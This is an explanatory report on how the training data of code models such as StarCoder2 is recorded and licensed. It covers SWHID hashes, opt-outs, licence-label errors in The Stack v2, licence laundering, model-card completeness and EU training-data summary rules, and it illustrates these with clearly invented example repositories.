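Since 2017, people have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so someone could try to pass one off as the other. According to SWHID's *Terms and definitions*, software can detect such files while it computes the hash, and the standard does not allow SHA-1 alone to identify them. The specification became an international standard in April 2025, as ISO/IEC's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025).

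Publishing identifiers instead of files saves space. The 528 million files in the 32 popular languages take up about 1.9 terabytes, while their SWHIDs would take up about 26 gigabytes. But to read or scan the files, users must fetch them from the archive. Bulk downloads require an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria, the French national research institute for digital science. Without one, users have to download the files individually, so in *How to download the dataset in bulk?* Chinglin asked for an alternative.

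### Checking whether BigCode used a file

A programmer who has a copy of a file can compute its SWHID with a few lines of Python:

```python
import hashlib

data = open("lexer.py", "rb").read()
header = b"blob " + str(len(data)).encode() + b"\0"
print("swh:1:cnt:" + hashlib.sha1(header + data).hexdigest())
```

The next step is to search the list of training files for the hash. The list is free, but Hugging Face first asks users to log in, share their email address and accept the terms of use.

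Suppose the three invented repositories from the previous section had been on GitHub in September 2023. BigCode would have removed `parsetree` because it is under the GPL, and kept `pocketlog` because it has no licence. It would also have kept `gridmath`, including the copy of `lexer.py` from `parsetree`, and labelled that copy MIT like the rest of the repository. If the copy survived the later filters, the owner of `parsetree` would find the hash of `lexer.py` in the list next to the name of `gridmath`, a project they may never have heard of.

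A match shows which file BigCode started from, but StarCoder2 was trained on slightly different text. In a discussion on Hugging Face, one of the dataset's makers explained that BigCode removed names, email addresses and access keys before training, while the archived files still contain them. BigCode also placed the repository's name and the file paths in front of the code about half the time.

A missing hash is harder to interpret. The owner may have edited the file since 2023, or a filter may have removed it. BigCode may also have dropped it as a near-duplicate and kept someone else's version, in which case the model was trained on almost the same code under a different hash.

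For such cases BigCode offers two other ways to search. A full-text index of the source code in The Stack v2 can find passages that are similar but not identical. A compact index of about 70 gigabytes, called a data portrait, finds only exact copies of long passages, but it also covers the documentation, textbooks and papers in the training data. Lozhkov and colleagues suggest using the data portrait as a quick first check for material that a coding tool has reproduced.

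Removing duplicates also makes it harder to credit authors. The training list gives the repository of the copy that BigCode kept, which is often the most popular one but may not be where the code was first written. For an exact copy, a researcher can use Software Heritage's graph to find the other repositories containing it. For a near copy, they would have to repeat BigCode's comparison on the larger dataset.

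The next edition fixes this problem. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in July 2026, lists every repository that contains a given file and gives near-duplicates a shared cluster number. It covers 224 million repositories, which Hugging Face copied directly from GitHub up to August 2025, and includes the files themselves. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the team found a bug in the version 2 pipeline that had discarded more files than intended.

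However, version 3 identifies files by the SHA-1 hash of the content alone, without the `blob` header, so the same file has a different identifier there than in the SWHID scheme. Comparing the two editions, or searching both for one file, requires computing both hashes.

### "Am I in The Stack?" and the opt-out

BigCode's *Am I in The Stack?* web page lets developers check for their code without hashing every file. They enter a GitHub username and choose a version of the dataset, and the page lists that user's repositories in it, with links to show when Software Heritage archived them. StarCoder2's training data came from version 2.0.1, so developers asking about that model need to select that version instead of the latest one.

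The page looks up usernames, not files. If the owner of `parsetree` had no other repositories, the page would report that their code is not in The Stack, even though `lexer.py` is there under `gridmath`. The page can therefore miss code that other people have copied, which a search by hash would find.

If the page finds repositories, it drafts an opt-out request. The developer posts this as an issue (a public message to a project's maintainers) in a GitHub repository that BigCode set up for these requests. They can ask BigCode to remove all their repositories or only some, and to remove their commits and GitHub issues as well. BigCode checks that the person owns the repositories and leaves them out of the next version. It also keeps a record of the request so that the code is not added back later.

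Before training StarCoder2, BigCode announced the plan on X and accepted opt-out requests until 20 November 2023. It then removed 22,066 source files from 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. Those files were about 0.003% of the 654 million in the malware scan. The low number does not show that other developers agreed, because an opt-out only works for people who hear about it, and most of those whose code is in the dataset had no dealings with BigCode.

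Only a repository's owner can make a request, which leaves out many of the people who wrote the code. In the NixOS Discourse thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the Linux distribution NixOS objected to the use of their work but could not opt out on behalf of the organisation. The procedure also has no step for finding copies in other people's repositories. The owner of `parsetree` can't withdraw `gridmath`, so the copied file could stay in the dataset.

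An opt-out changes future versions of the dataset but not models already trained on it. BigCode released StarCoder2's weights for anyone to download, and Lozhkov and colleagues acknowledge that retracting weights after release is nearly impossible. A later section covers whether the weights still hold anything of a particular file. BigCode requires people who download the dataset to move to the latest usable version, so that newer opt-outs apply to models trained afterwards.

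This rule makes record-keeping harder, because each time BigCode honours a request, the current list moves further from the one it used for StarCoder2. If a developer opts out in 2026, their code may disappear from the latest version, but it was still in the 2023 training data. An accurate record of the model requires the old list, including the entries for files that BigCode has since withdrawn. Publishing hashes helps because BigCode can keep a withdrawn file's identifier without continuing to distribute the file.

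### StarCoder2's other training data

The list of source files does not cover everything that BigCode used. For the largest StarCoder2 model, source code from the archive made up 775 billion of 913 billion tokens, or about 85%. The rest came from these sources:

| Source | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 30.3 |
| Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code, text and results) | 31.0 |
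| GitHub pull requests (proposed changes and their discussion) | 19.5 |
| OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages | 14.4 |
| GitHub issues | 11.1 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Overflow | 10.3 |
| Wikipedia | 6.1 |
| Compiled versions of short programs | 6.0 |
| Small sets of mathematics and coding problems | 5.8 |
| Notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science site | 1.7 |
| Software documentation and textbooks | 1.6 |

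Some of this material also came from Software Heritage, including the Jupyter notebooks and the code in the pull requests. But a SWHID for a source file does not help someone who wrote a textbook or a Stack Overflow answer. BigCode collected 3,541 free programming books and documentation from many websites. It did not apply the opt-out to the documentation, the papers, Wikipedia, Stack Overflow or the mathematics. People who wrote the documentation, books and papers can search the data portrait for exact passages, but it does not give them an itemised list with licences.

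Code can also enter through these other sources, because programmers often paste functions into documentation and Stack Overflow answers. A function from a GPL project could reach the model that way even if BigCode had removed the project. The list of source files would not include the original file's SWHID, because the page containing the pasted function is a different file.

An outsider can rebuild much of BigCode's selection from the archive and check it for mistakes, but can't tell from the published list whether the training also used unlisted files.

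### Who owns a file

Roberto Di Cosmo, the director of Software Heritage, reviewed what he had learned from the project at a meeting in Paris on 8 May 2026. In *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons*, Di Cosmo (2026) calls transparency easy because a model's makers can publish SWHIDs and point to the archive without sharing petabytes of data. He says the difficult part is establishing who really owns a source file and what others may do with it.

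A SWHID does not help determine who owns a file, because ownership depends on the file's history. To tell which of two repositories copied `lexer.py` from the other, someone has to compare dates, read headers and sometimes ask the developers. Di Cosmo also lists the cost of detecting licences at this scale as an obstacle, and says that attributing a model's output to its sources is challenging.

His proposed answer is CodeCommons, a project to add the missing information to the archive so that each company does not have to collect it separately. It started in Paris in January 2025 with a two-year plan, according to IEEE Spectrum's *CodeCommons Is a New Project for Open Source Coding AIs* (2025). Di Cosmo now says the project will run for 32 months, with 5 million euros of French funding.

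CodeCommons plans to run licence scanners such as FOSSology and ScanCode over the archive and to record each project's dependencies. It would also collect issues and pull requests, so that model makers could take more of their data from a source with stable identifiers. Other parts of CodeCommons cover finding similar code and tracing where code originated. Di Cosmo reported a proposal for automatic opt-outs and first prototypes of a search for code with similar meaning.

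If a shared database of file licences works, model makers could select files by licence without scanning everything themselves, and publish a list that others can check. But every model maker who relied on the database would also repeat any licence errors in it.

Several recent models already depend on The Stack in this way. Di Cosmo lists:

- Apertus, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, which used The Stack v1.2 and an educational selection from The Stack v2;
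- K2-V2, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi;
- Param2, from the Indian project BharatGen;
- work by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with a subset of The Stack v2.

Apertus's selection from version 2 came through Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text and code. Common Pile's *Stack V2* contains 218 million files from repositories that appeared to have open licences. Common Pile relied on the licences that BigCode had detected, so a file that BigCode wrongly labelled MIT could pass into Common Pile and from there into another model's training data.

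## Why the licence labels in The Stack v2 are often wrong

BigCode labelled each file with the licence it found for the surrounding folder or repository. The label is wrong if someone copied the file from a project with different licence terms. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked up the history of 583 million files from the dataset. About one in ten had first appeared in a different repository from the one BigCode recorded. For 22 million files, or 3.9% of the total, the two repositories also had different kinds of licence.

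### How a correct scan gives a wrong label

In the earlier example, the MIT project `gridmath` contained a copy of `lexer.py` from the GPL project `parsetree`, with the GPL header still in place. Suppose the `gridmath` developers had deleted the header. BigCode's process would then have gone like this:

1. ScanCode reads the `LICENSE` file in `gridmath`, finds the MIT text and reports MIT.
2. BigCode applies MIT to every file in the folder, including `lexer.py`.
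3. BigCode removes `parsetree` because it is under the GPL, so the copy is the only version left.
4. The training list gives the hash of the copy, the repository name `gridmath` and the licence MIT.

ScanCode correctly found the MIT licence in the `LICENSE` file, but the `gridmath` developers could license only their own code. A scan of `lexer.py` itself would find no licence text, as with the copied file in `tally`, so someone has to find out where the file came from.

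If the developers had left the header in place, the label would still be MIT, but a scan of every file would have caught the error.

### Finding a file's first commit

Jahanshahi and Mockus used World of Code, the collection of public project histories that He and colleagues used to study copying. It holds over 26 billion file versions, each indexed by the same Git hash that a SWHID contains, so the researchers could look up BigCode's files without downloading them.

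When several projects contain the same file, World of Code sorts the commits that added it by date. Jahanshahi and Mockus treated the project with the earliest commit as the file's origin and checked whether it matched the file's repository in The Stack v2. If it didn't, they compared BigCode's licence label with World of Code's licence for the original project.

World of Code's licence records come from a separate study, *OSS License Identification at Scale* (2024), in which Jahanshahi, Reid and colleagues scanned every file with "license" in its path. They matched the text to known licences with winnowing, which compares selected fingerprints of short passages and so tolerates small changes. This search would miss a licence in a file named `COPYING`, where GNU projects traditionally put the GPL, so some projects counted as having no licence may be under the GPL.

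The look-up works only for exact copies. If the `gridmath` developers delete the header, the hash changes, and World of Code treats the result as a new file that began in `gridmath`. The two methods therefore catch different errors:

| How `lexer.py` reached `gridmath` | BigCode's label | Header scan finds the GPL? | First-commit look-up finds `parsetree`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied with its GPL header | MIT | Yes | Yes |
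| Copied unchanged, but the original never had a header | MIT | No | Yes |
| Copied, and the header deleted | MIT | No | No |

The middle case can arise because many projects put their licence only in one file at the top of the repository. A developer who copies a single source file from such a project leaves the licence behind without deleting anything.

### What Jahanshahi and Mockus found

The researchers checked two lists of files: what they call the full dataset, and a smaller training list in 17 programming languages, which BigCode had filtered and cleared of near-duplicates.

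| | Full list | Smaller list |
|---|---|---|
| Unique files | 582,933,549 | 87,175,702 |
| Found in more than one project | 90,303,809 (15.49%) | 9,848,987 (11.30%) |
| Of those, different origin from BigCode's record | 60,871,173 (67.41%) | 6,084,285 (61.78%) |
| Of those, different kind of licence | 22,460,445 (36.90%) | 1,665,996 (27.38%) |

Each percentage is a share of the row above. The origin differed for 10.4% of all files in the full list, and the kind of licence differed for 3.9%. In the smaller list, the origin differed for 7.0% of all files and the kind of licence for 1.9%.

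BigCode built the smaller list by filtering the larger dataset, so every file in the smaller list should also be in the full list. Jahanshahi and Mockus found an overlap of only 26%. They also cite BigCode's figure of over 3 billion files for the whole dataset. Their full list was therefore probably incomplete, and percentages based on it may not hold for the rest of the dataset.

The licence conflicts were of four kinds:

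| BigCode's label | Licence of the original project | Full list | Smaller list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None found | 10,257,891 | 721,920 |
| None found | Permissive | 9,309,959 | 658,085 |
| None found | Restrictive | 1,868,500 | 193,358 |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1,024,095 | 92,633 |

The invented `lexer.py` would belong in the last row if it had never had a header. In the full list, 11.3 million files (1.9%) had a permissive label although the project where they first appeared had a restrictive licence or none that World of Code could find. For another 9.3 million files, BigCode had missed a permissive licence.

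Jahanshahi and Mockus compared only these broad categories. If a file came from an MIT project and BigCode labelled it Apache-2.0, they counted the licences as the same. But the label would give the wrong conditions, and anyone who used the record to credit the author would credit the wrong project.

Some of the conflicts may not be errors. The owner of a file can publish it in two repositories under different licences, and both labels are correct. A GPL project can also include a file with its own MIT notice, and someone who copies that file into an MIT repository has done nothing wrong. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that they used each project's overall licence, which may not apply to every file. The earliest public commit can also be misleading, because the code may have existed elsewhere before it was made public.

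However, the figures leave out every copy that someone edited, even by a single character. The 1.9% is therefore an estimate for exact copies only and doesn't give the total number of wrong labels.

### Known security flaws in the same files

Jahanshahi and Mockus also used the file histories to look for outdated code. The origin and licence figures above cover all files, but for most of this work they used a random sample of 4,553,119 files, 1/128 of the full list, chosen by hash. They could not connect 2.53% of the sample to any commit. World of Code had a newer version of 17.30% of the sampled files. Of the updated files, 17.31% had received what looked like a bug fix, judging by words such as "fix" or "error" in the commit message. The researchers read 20 of these commits and found that three were not clearly bug fixes.

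They then searched the whole smaller list for files that developers had later changed to fix a publicly catalogued security flaw, and found 19,944. The fixes mentioned 6,947 different flaws. The search was possible because BigCode had published a hash for every file.

### An earlier search for copyleft code

A year earlier, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues had looked for copyleft code in six public training sets, including The Stack v1 (*An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, 2024). They collected 35 million files by downloading up to 10,000 repositories in each of 32 programming languages, all under version 2 or 3 of the GPL or under the AGPL, a related licence that also covers software offered over a network. They compared the hashes of these files with those of 514 million files in the training sets, and searched the comment at the top of each training file for the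 names of the same licences.

| Training set | Selected for permissive licences? | Exact copies of files in copyleft repositories | Copyleft licence named in opening comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 6.14% | 0.78% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 5.49% | 0.05% |
| The Pile | No | 22.80% | 4.56% |
| CodeParrot | No | 14.34% | 15.21% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 4.81% | 6.56% |
| CodeClippy | No | 11.24% | 3.97% |

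The figures for opening comments are stronger evidence of wrong labels. In The Stack v1, 2,067,830 files had an opening comment that named one of these licences, although BigCode had selected the repositories for their permissive licences. A header scan would have found these files. Some may still be false positives, since a comment can mention the GPL without placing the file under it.

The figures for exact copies are harder to interpret, because a match does not show which project had the file first. GPL projects can legally include MIT code and often do, and each such file would count as a match. GitHub-Code was not filtered for permissive licences but had a lower share of matches than The Stack v1, so the measure may partly reflect how often developers copy popular files in either direction. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that a duplicate does not prove a violation. Jahanshahi and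 Mockus could check which project had a file first because they had dates from World of Code.

Katzy and colleagues also searched for other statements about ownership or copying, and found them in 5,073,823 opening comments in The Stack v1. Some were clear objections, such as notices that the code was confidential. But one of the search phrases, "following conditions are met", is part of the standard BSD licence. The 5 million must therefore include many ordinary permissive notices, so it can't be used to count authors who objected to copying.

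### Licence laundering

Licence laundering means republishing a work under a licence you had no right to grant, whether or not you knew that. The `gridmath` developers did this when they put `lexer.py` in an MIT-licensed repository. BigCode then repeated the MIT label in its dataset.

The same thing can happen to whole datasets. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) describes a model under Apache-2.0 whose makers list 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, and three have ShareAlike terms, which require adaptations to stay under the same licence. The model's label shows neither fact. The paper's term for replacing one kind of licence with another is "category laundering". Whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data is a separate legal question, but a record that shows only the final label omits the facts needed to answer it.

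A dataset's own licence can cause similar confusion, even when its publisher has done nothing wrong, because it covers only the collection. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, The Stack v3 is under the Open Data Commons Attribution licence, but users must also honour the licences of the original repositories. A reader who found only the Open Data Commons licence in an AI BOM could easily mistake it for the licence of the code.

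### Files with no licence

BigCode also kept files for which it found no licence. Nobody has general permission to copy such code, but the "no licence" label can also be wrong. Of the 60.9 million files whose recorded origin differed from World of Code's, BigCode labelled 37.8 million as having no licence. World of Code also lists no licence for 26.6 million of these, but it links 9.3 million to projects with permissive licences and 1.9 million to projects with restrictive ones.

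A dataset maker who drops all files without a licence avoids the 1.9 million restrictive files but also loses the 9.3 million permissive ones. With a better record of origins, they could remove only the restrictive files.

### How the Common Pile and GPT-NL chose their code

Some dataset makers have responded to these problems by accepting less material. The Common Pile includes only works whose licences let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) report that they left out sources when they were not confident that the licence information came from the copyright holder. They checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept 537. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, because false licences are so common on YouTube.

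For the code, they relied on BigCode's labels instead of checking it in this way, and they also required every licence found in a repository to be open. That requirement would exclude `gridmath` if its developers had copied the GPL licence file along with `lexer.py`, but not if they had copied only `lexer.py`.

Removing every file without a licence label from Jahanshahi and Mockus's full list would eliminate half of the 22.5 million licence conflicts. The other half, the 11.3 million files with doubtful permissive labels, would remain. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that licence laundering is very hard to detect completely, and that they have found no reliable way to identify licensed text automatically. They mention developers who write things like "Licensed under MIT-ish terms".

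GPT-NL, a Dutch government-funded project to train a language model, is stricter about which licences it accepts. Its public dataset, described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), includes code only if it is under Apache-2.0, MIT, BSD (with two or three clauses) or the Unlicense, under which authors give up their rights. Van Oort and colleagues chose these licences because they are common and their terms are the easiest to apply to training. They also exclude ShareAlike text as a precaution, because a court might treat a model as a derivative of its training data.

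Accepting only a few licences makes it easier to work out which conditions apply, but it does not make the labels more accurate. `lexer.py` would pass because it is labelled MIT, one of the accepted licences. GPT-NL's code comes entirely from Common Corpus, another large open dataset. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this code came from versions 1 and 2 of The Stack. A mistake in BigCode's labels can therefore reach GPT-NL through two datasets whose code is presented as permissively licensed.

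### What stricter rules cost

Leaving out copyleft code removes a large part of the available code. The blog post *obtaining source code for training llms* (Shape of Code, 2024) gives a rough estimate that 20–25% of the files on GitHub are copyleft.

Later filtering can remove far more than the licence rules do. The Common Pile's 218 million code files take up about 4.8 terabytes. Before training their own models, Kandpal and colleagues kept only well-documented, educational code in 15 languages and formats. This left 70 million files and 260 gigabytes, a cut of about 95% by volume for reasons other than licences.

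The 7-billion-weight model Comma v0.1-1T did much better on coding tests than older models of similar size trained on the same amount of text. It did worse overall than Qwen3 8B, but Qwen3 had 36 times as much training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from the licence rules. GPT-NL has 232 billion tokens of code, compared with 775 billion for the largest StarCoder2 model. The two projects count tokens differently and apply different filters, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much code GPT-NL's stricter rules exclude.

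With better checks, dataset makers could remove fewer files. They could scan every header, look up the first commit of every exact copy, and compare near-copies with copyleft code before discarding the copyleft code. The last step could catch `lexer.py` without its header, since most of the code would still match `parsetree`. But *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, describes handling near-identical code under different licences as an open research problem. Even a good match does not show who copied from whom, and code that began in a private project may have no earlier public version to match.

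An SPDX record can show this uncertainty. For `lexer.py`, the maker could enter MIT as the declared licence, because `gridmath` states it, and `NOASSERTION` as the concluded licence until someone has traced the file. If a reviewer finds the original in `parsetree`, they can change the conclusion to `GPL-3.0-only`. BigCode's list has one set of detected licences per file and no field for a reviewer's conclusion, so a reader cannot tell whether someone has checked a label or a program copied it from the nearest `LICENSE` file.

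## What model and dataset pages on Hugging Face record

BigCode's list of hashes is unusual. For most models that anyone can download, the nearest thing to a bill of materials is the model's page on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the page displays the README file in the model's repository, and the publisher can put a short block of metadata at the top. If Example Lab had published both `trio` and `trio-coder` there, the block for the model might read:

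```yaml
---
license: apache-2.0
datasets:
- example-lab/trio
---
```

The publisher types these values, picks them from a menu or lets an upload library add them. The dataset entry is the name of a repository on the site, without a version or a hash.

A third field, `base_model`, names the model the publisher started from. It matters because many models on the site are fine-tuned or compressed versions of others. Someone who fine-tunes a coding model on a thousand examples may list only those examples under `datasets`, although nearly all the code the model was trained on is in the base model's training data.

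### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of an AI BOM a program could fill in from these pages. They collected the records of 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran a free generator from OWASP, the foundation behind CycloneDX. The generator reads a model's page, writes a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness out of 100.

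The score has five categories. In each one, the generator divides the number of fields present by the number possible and multiplies the result by the category's points:

| Category | Points | Average share of the points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as the format version | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as the supplier and purpose | 20 | 40.00% |
| Basic information, such as the name and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
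| Model card, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 19.51% |
| External references, such as papers and code | 10 | 68.02% |

The generator adds up the five results and reduces the total if fields are missing. The reduction is 10% for two or three missing critical fields, 20% for four or more, and 5% for five or more missing "important" fields.

Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, with a mean of 54.31. A score near 50 means very little, because a model with the lowest observed result in every category would still get 49.1 points, or 46.6 after a 5% penalty, which is the lowest score in the sample. The first 20 points come from fields such as the file's serial number, which the generator can supply for any model. Fields within a category count equally, so a publisher gets no more points for naming the training data than for giving the settings of the training run.

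A licence appeared in 73.14% of the files and a dataset in 39.35%. About 32% had both and 20% had neither.

These figures cover models that people use. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that only 7.1% of all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025 named a training dataset in their metadata. The two counts differ in date and method, but much of the gap probably comes from the many little-used models that Erfan and colleagues left out.

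### Why a full field may be wrong

The generator checks whether a field has content, not whether the content is true or useful. Nearly every file (99.99%) had a model description, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of them (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

An empty field can mislead too. None of the 97,940 files had an entry for intended use, although Hugging Face tells publishers to describe it in the model card. This suggests that the generator failed to find the information, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect the results. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists extraction and completeness scoring among the parts that the foundation is still improving.

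A wrong licence is harder to detect than placeholder text because it looks the same as a correct one. *Don't Trust the Label* gives the example of the dataset Books3, which circulated under an MIT label although it contained 196,640 books from a pirate library. A generator would read `mit` and count the field as filled. It would do the same if Example Lab put `mit` on the page for `trio`, even though two of the four files are under the GPL and one has no licence.

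A dataset name is also of little help if the dataset is private or has changed since training.

### How licence notices get lost

Even a correct label such as `mit` contains neither the copyright notice nor the licence text that redistributors must include.

*Permissive-Washing* measured how often the full licence text and notice were present. The researchers linked datasets to models through Hugging Face's metadata, and models to applications by searching Python code on GitHub for commands that load a model by name. From 124,278 chains of dataset, model and application, they selected the 28,724 in which all three had an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. They then ran ScanCode on the files likely to hold licence information, including the README, and counted a licence text as present if at least 90% of it was there.

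| | Number | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. The search could have missed texts in unusual places, but a full scan of 1,089 repositories suggests that this explains little of the result. The share of repositories where the search missed every licence that the full scan found was only 1.4% for datasets and 2.2% for models.

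Large companies did no better than other publishers. The researchers checked 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and found both the licence text and a notice in seven of them. They suggest that the design of the two sites is partly responsible. GitHub users expect a `LICENSE` file at the top of a repository, whereas Hugging Face users choose a licence in the page's metadata.

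A publisher who owns a work doesn't break its licence by leaving out the licence text, but the omission makes it harder for others to follow the licence when they pass the work on. They can easily find the standard wording of the MIT licence, but not the line that names the copyright holder. The Hugging Face account name may be a nickname or belong to someone who only uploaded a copy. The problem is smaller with Apache-2.0, because it requires redistributors to supply the licence text and keep whatever notices came with the work. *Permissive-Washing* argues that without the licence text and notices, the permission itself becomes uncertain and reuse may fall outside the licence.

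For code, the loss can begin before anyone creates a dataset page. The example dataset `trio` contains `solve.py` from the MIT project `gridmath`, but not the project's `LICENSE` file. If `solve.py` has no header, the notice goes missing in these steps:

1. Example Lab copies `solve.py` into `trio` and leaves behind the file that names the copyright holder.
2. It trains `trio-coder` and publishes the weights with the label `apache-2.0`.
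3. A developer builds an editor plug-in around `trio-coder` and publishes it under the developer's own name.

By the third step, the developer has no way to learn from the model's page that `gridmath` exists, let alone whom to credit.

Even when a dataset or model includes a notice, the next model or application in the chain often omits it. The researchers took the few datasets and models that had both a full text and a notice, and searched for the same notice one step down the chain. Of 58 links from a dataset to a model, 16 (27.59%) kept the notice. Of 2,104 links from a model to an application, 121 (5.75%) did. The search ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation but would miss a reworded notice, and 58 links is a small sample.

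The low figure for applications probably makes broken licences look more common than they are. A program that loads a model by name often contains only the name, and the user's computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face. As with ordinary software, a developer who never distributes the weights may not have to include a notice, but a company that ships them inside its product does.

The type of licence can also change along the chain. In a separate set of chains, *Don't Trust the Label* found that only 0.9% of copyleft labels on datasets also appeared on the models trained on them, while 93.1% were replaced by a permissive label. The licence of BigCode's first StarCoder model forbids certain uses, but of the 321 applications that load the model and declare a licence, 314 declare one of a different kind. This is not necessarily a breach, because an application's label may cover only the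 developer's own code. But anyone who reads only that label will not learn about the restrictions on the model.

### What counts as a licence conflict

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, looked for contradictions between licences along such chains. "LLMware" is their word for software built around a large language model. They traced 12,180 GitHub repositories to 3,988 models and 708 datasets, and recorded each one's declared licence.

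To compare two licences, they broke each into 23 terms, such as distribution and commercial use. For every term, a licence says that the user can, cannot or must do something. The rule is that a work may not be more permissive than what it was built from:

- If the earlier licence says "cannot", the later one must say "cannot" too.
- If the earlier licence says "must", the later one must repeat the duty.
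- If the earlier licence says "can", the later one may say anything.

The researchers counted a conflict if any term failed. They assumed that users do not have any right the licence doesn't mention, and that any duty it doesn't mention is optional.

By this rule, 35,726 of 68,778 chains (52%) had at least one conflict. A lawyer checking ordinary software would not call many of these conflicts. An Apache-2.0 model trained on an MIT dataset counts as one because Apache-2.0 expressly grants patent rights and MIT does not mention patents, but developers routinely combine code under these two licences, as in the two libraries of the `tally` example. Pairs of MIT and Apache-2.0 made up about 23% of the conflicts between software and models. In more than half of those conflicts, one side had no licence at all. This is a gap in the record rather than a contradiction between licences, though it is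 still a real problem for anyone who needs permission.

The rule also flags Apache-2.0 models trained on datasets under CC0, which owners use to give up their copyright as far as the law allows. These made up 5.29% of the conflicts between models and datasets. More serious cases, such as an Apache-2.0 model trained on a dataset that forbids commercial use, made up 2.45%.

A mismatch between a model's license and its dataset's license is a conflict only if the dataset's terms bind the model. Whether they do is disputed, and *Permissive-Washing* does not settle the question. If they do not, these mismatches have no legal effect on the model, but mismatches between an application and the model it uses could still be conflicts.

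Developers' reactions give some idea of how many conflicts matter in practice. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to the projects' developers. The researchers chose popular projects and problems that a change of licence could fix. The developers confirmed 11 conflicts, rejected nine and had not responded to the other 40. They had fixed eight of the 11. None of the 11 was a mismatch between MIT and Apache-2.0. Nine were between software and a model, often a model with restrictions on use, and two were between a model and its dataset.

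### Looking for code that the models had not seen

Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) needed information about training data for *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, a study of how confidently 18 models predict code in different programming languages. They used perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token. Perplexity can be misleadingly low on a file that was in the training data, so they needed files that the models had not seen.

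According to its documentation, Meta's first LLaMA model used GitHub data only from projects under the Apache, BSD and MIT licences. The researchers therefore collected projects under the GPL and related copyleft licences, removed any that were also in LLaMA's list of projects, and sampled 2,254 files from 881 projects in 14 languages.

But the first LLaMA was not one of the 18 models. Of those 18, only the three sizes of StarCoder2 had a documented licence filter of their own. For the other 15, which include versions of CodeLlama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and later LLaMA models, Kotti and colleagues could not confirm whether the training data included GPL code. Versions of CodeLlama were also among the 269 models that shared the highest completeness score in Erfan and colleagues' audit, so a page can earn the top score without showing whether the training data included GPL code.

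A licence filter is also weak evidence of whether a model was trained on a particular file. LLaMA's filter covered its GitHub data but not its web pages, which could contain GPL code, and BigCode's filter let through copies labelled with the wrong licence. For StarCoder2, a researcher can instead look up a file's Git hash in BigCode's training list. Kotti and colleagues had already used these hashes to remove duplicate files from their sample, and could use them to discard exact matches with the training data.

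## Training-data summaries required in the European Union and California

Most publishers on Hugging Face leave the optional dataset field blank, and the G7 elements are also voluntary. The European Union and California now require companies to publish a summary of their training data, but neither law requires a list of files. If a company trained a model on every public repository on GitHub, it would have to include the domain name `github.com` in the EU summary and a general description of the source in the California one. It would not have to name any repository or licence in either.

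### The EU's summary form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, which includes most large models that write code, though perhaps not a small one built only to complete lines of code. According to Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It should also be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed", and take account of trade secrets.

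Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which followed a consultation with more than 430 responses. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning:

| Part of the form | What the provider must give |
|---|---|
| Provider and model | Names, version, release date and any model it was built from |
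| Size and content | A broad size range for each kind of data, and a general description |
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Other public datasets | A general description |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Yes or no, and the kind of data (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled data | The crawlers and how they behave, the dates, the types of website and the top domain names |
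| User data | Yes or no, the kind of data, and the services that collected it |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it, with links to their summaries |
| Other sources | A description |
| Copyright opt-outs | Steps taken to respect owners who have reserved their rights |
| Illegal content | Steps taken to remove it |

The form's size ranges are very wide. For text, the choices are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The largest StarCoder2 model's training data, at 913 billion tokens, falls in the same range as a dataset ten times that size. The form lists "source code" as an example of text content, so code has no category of its own.

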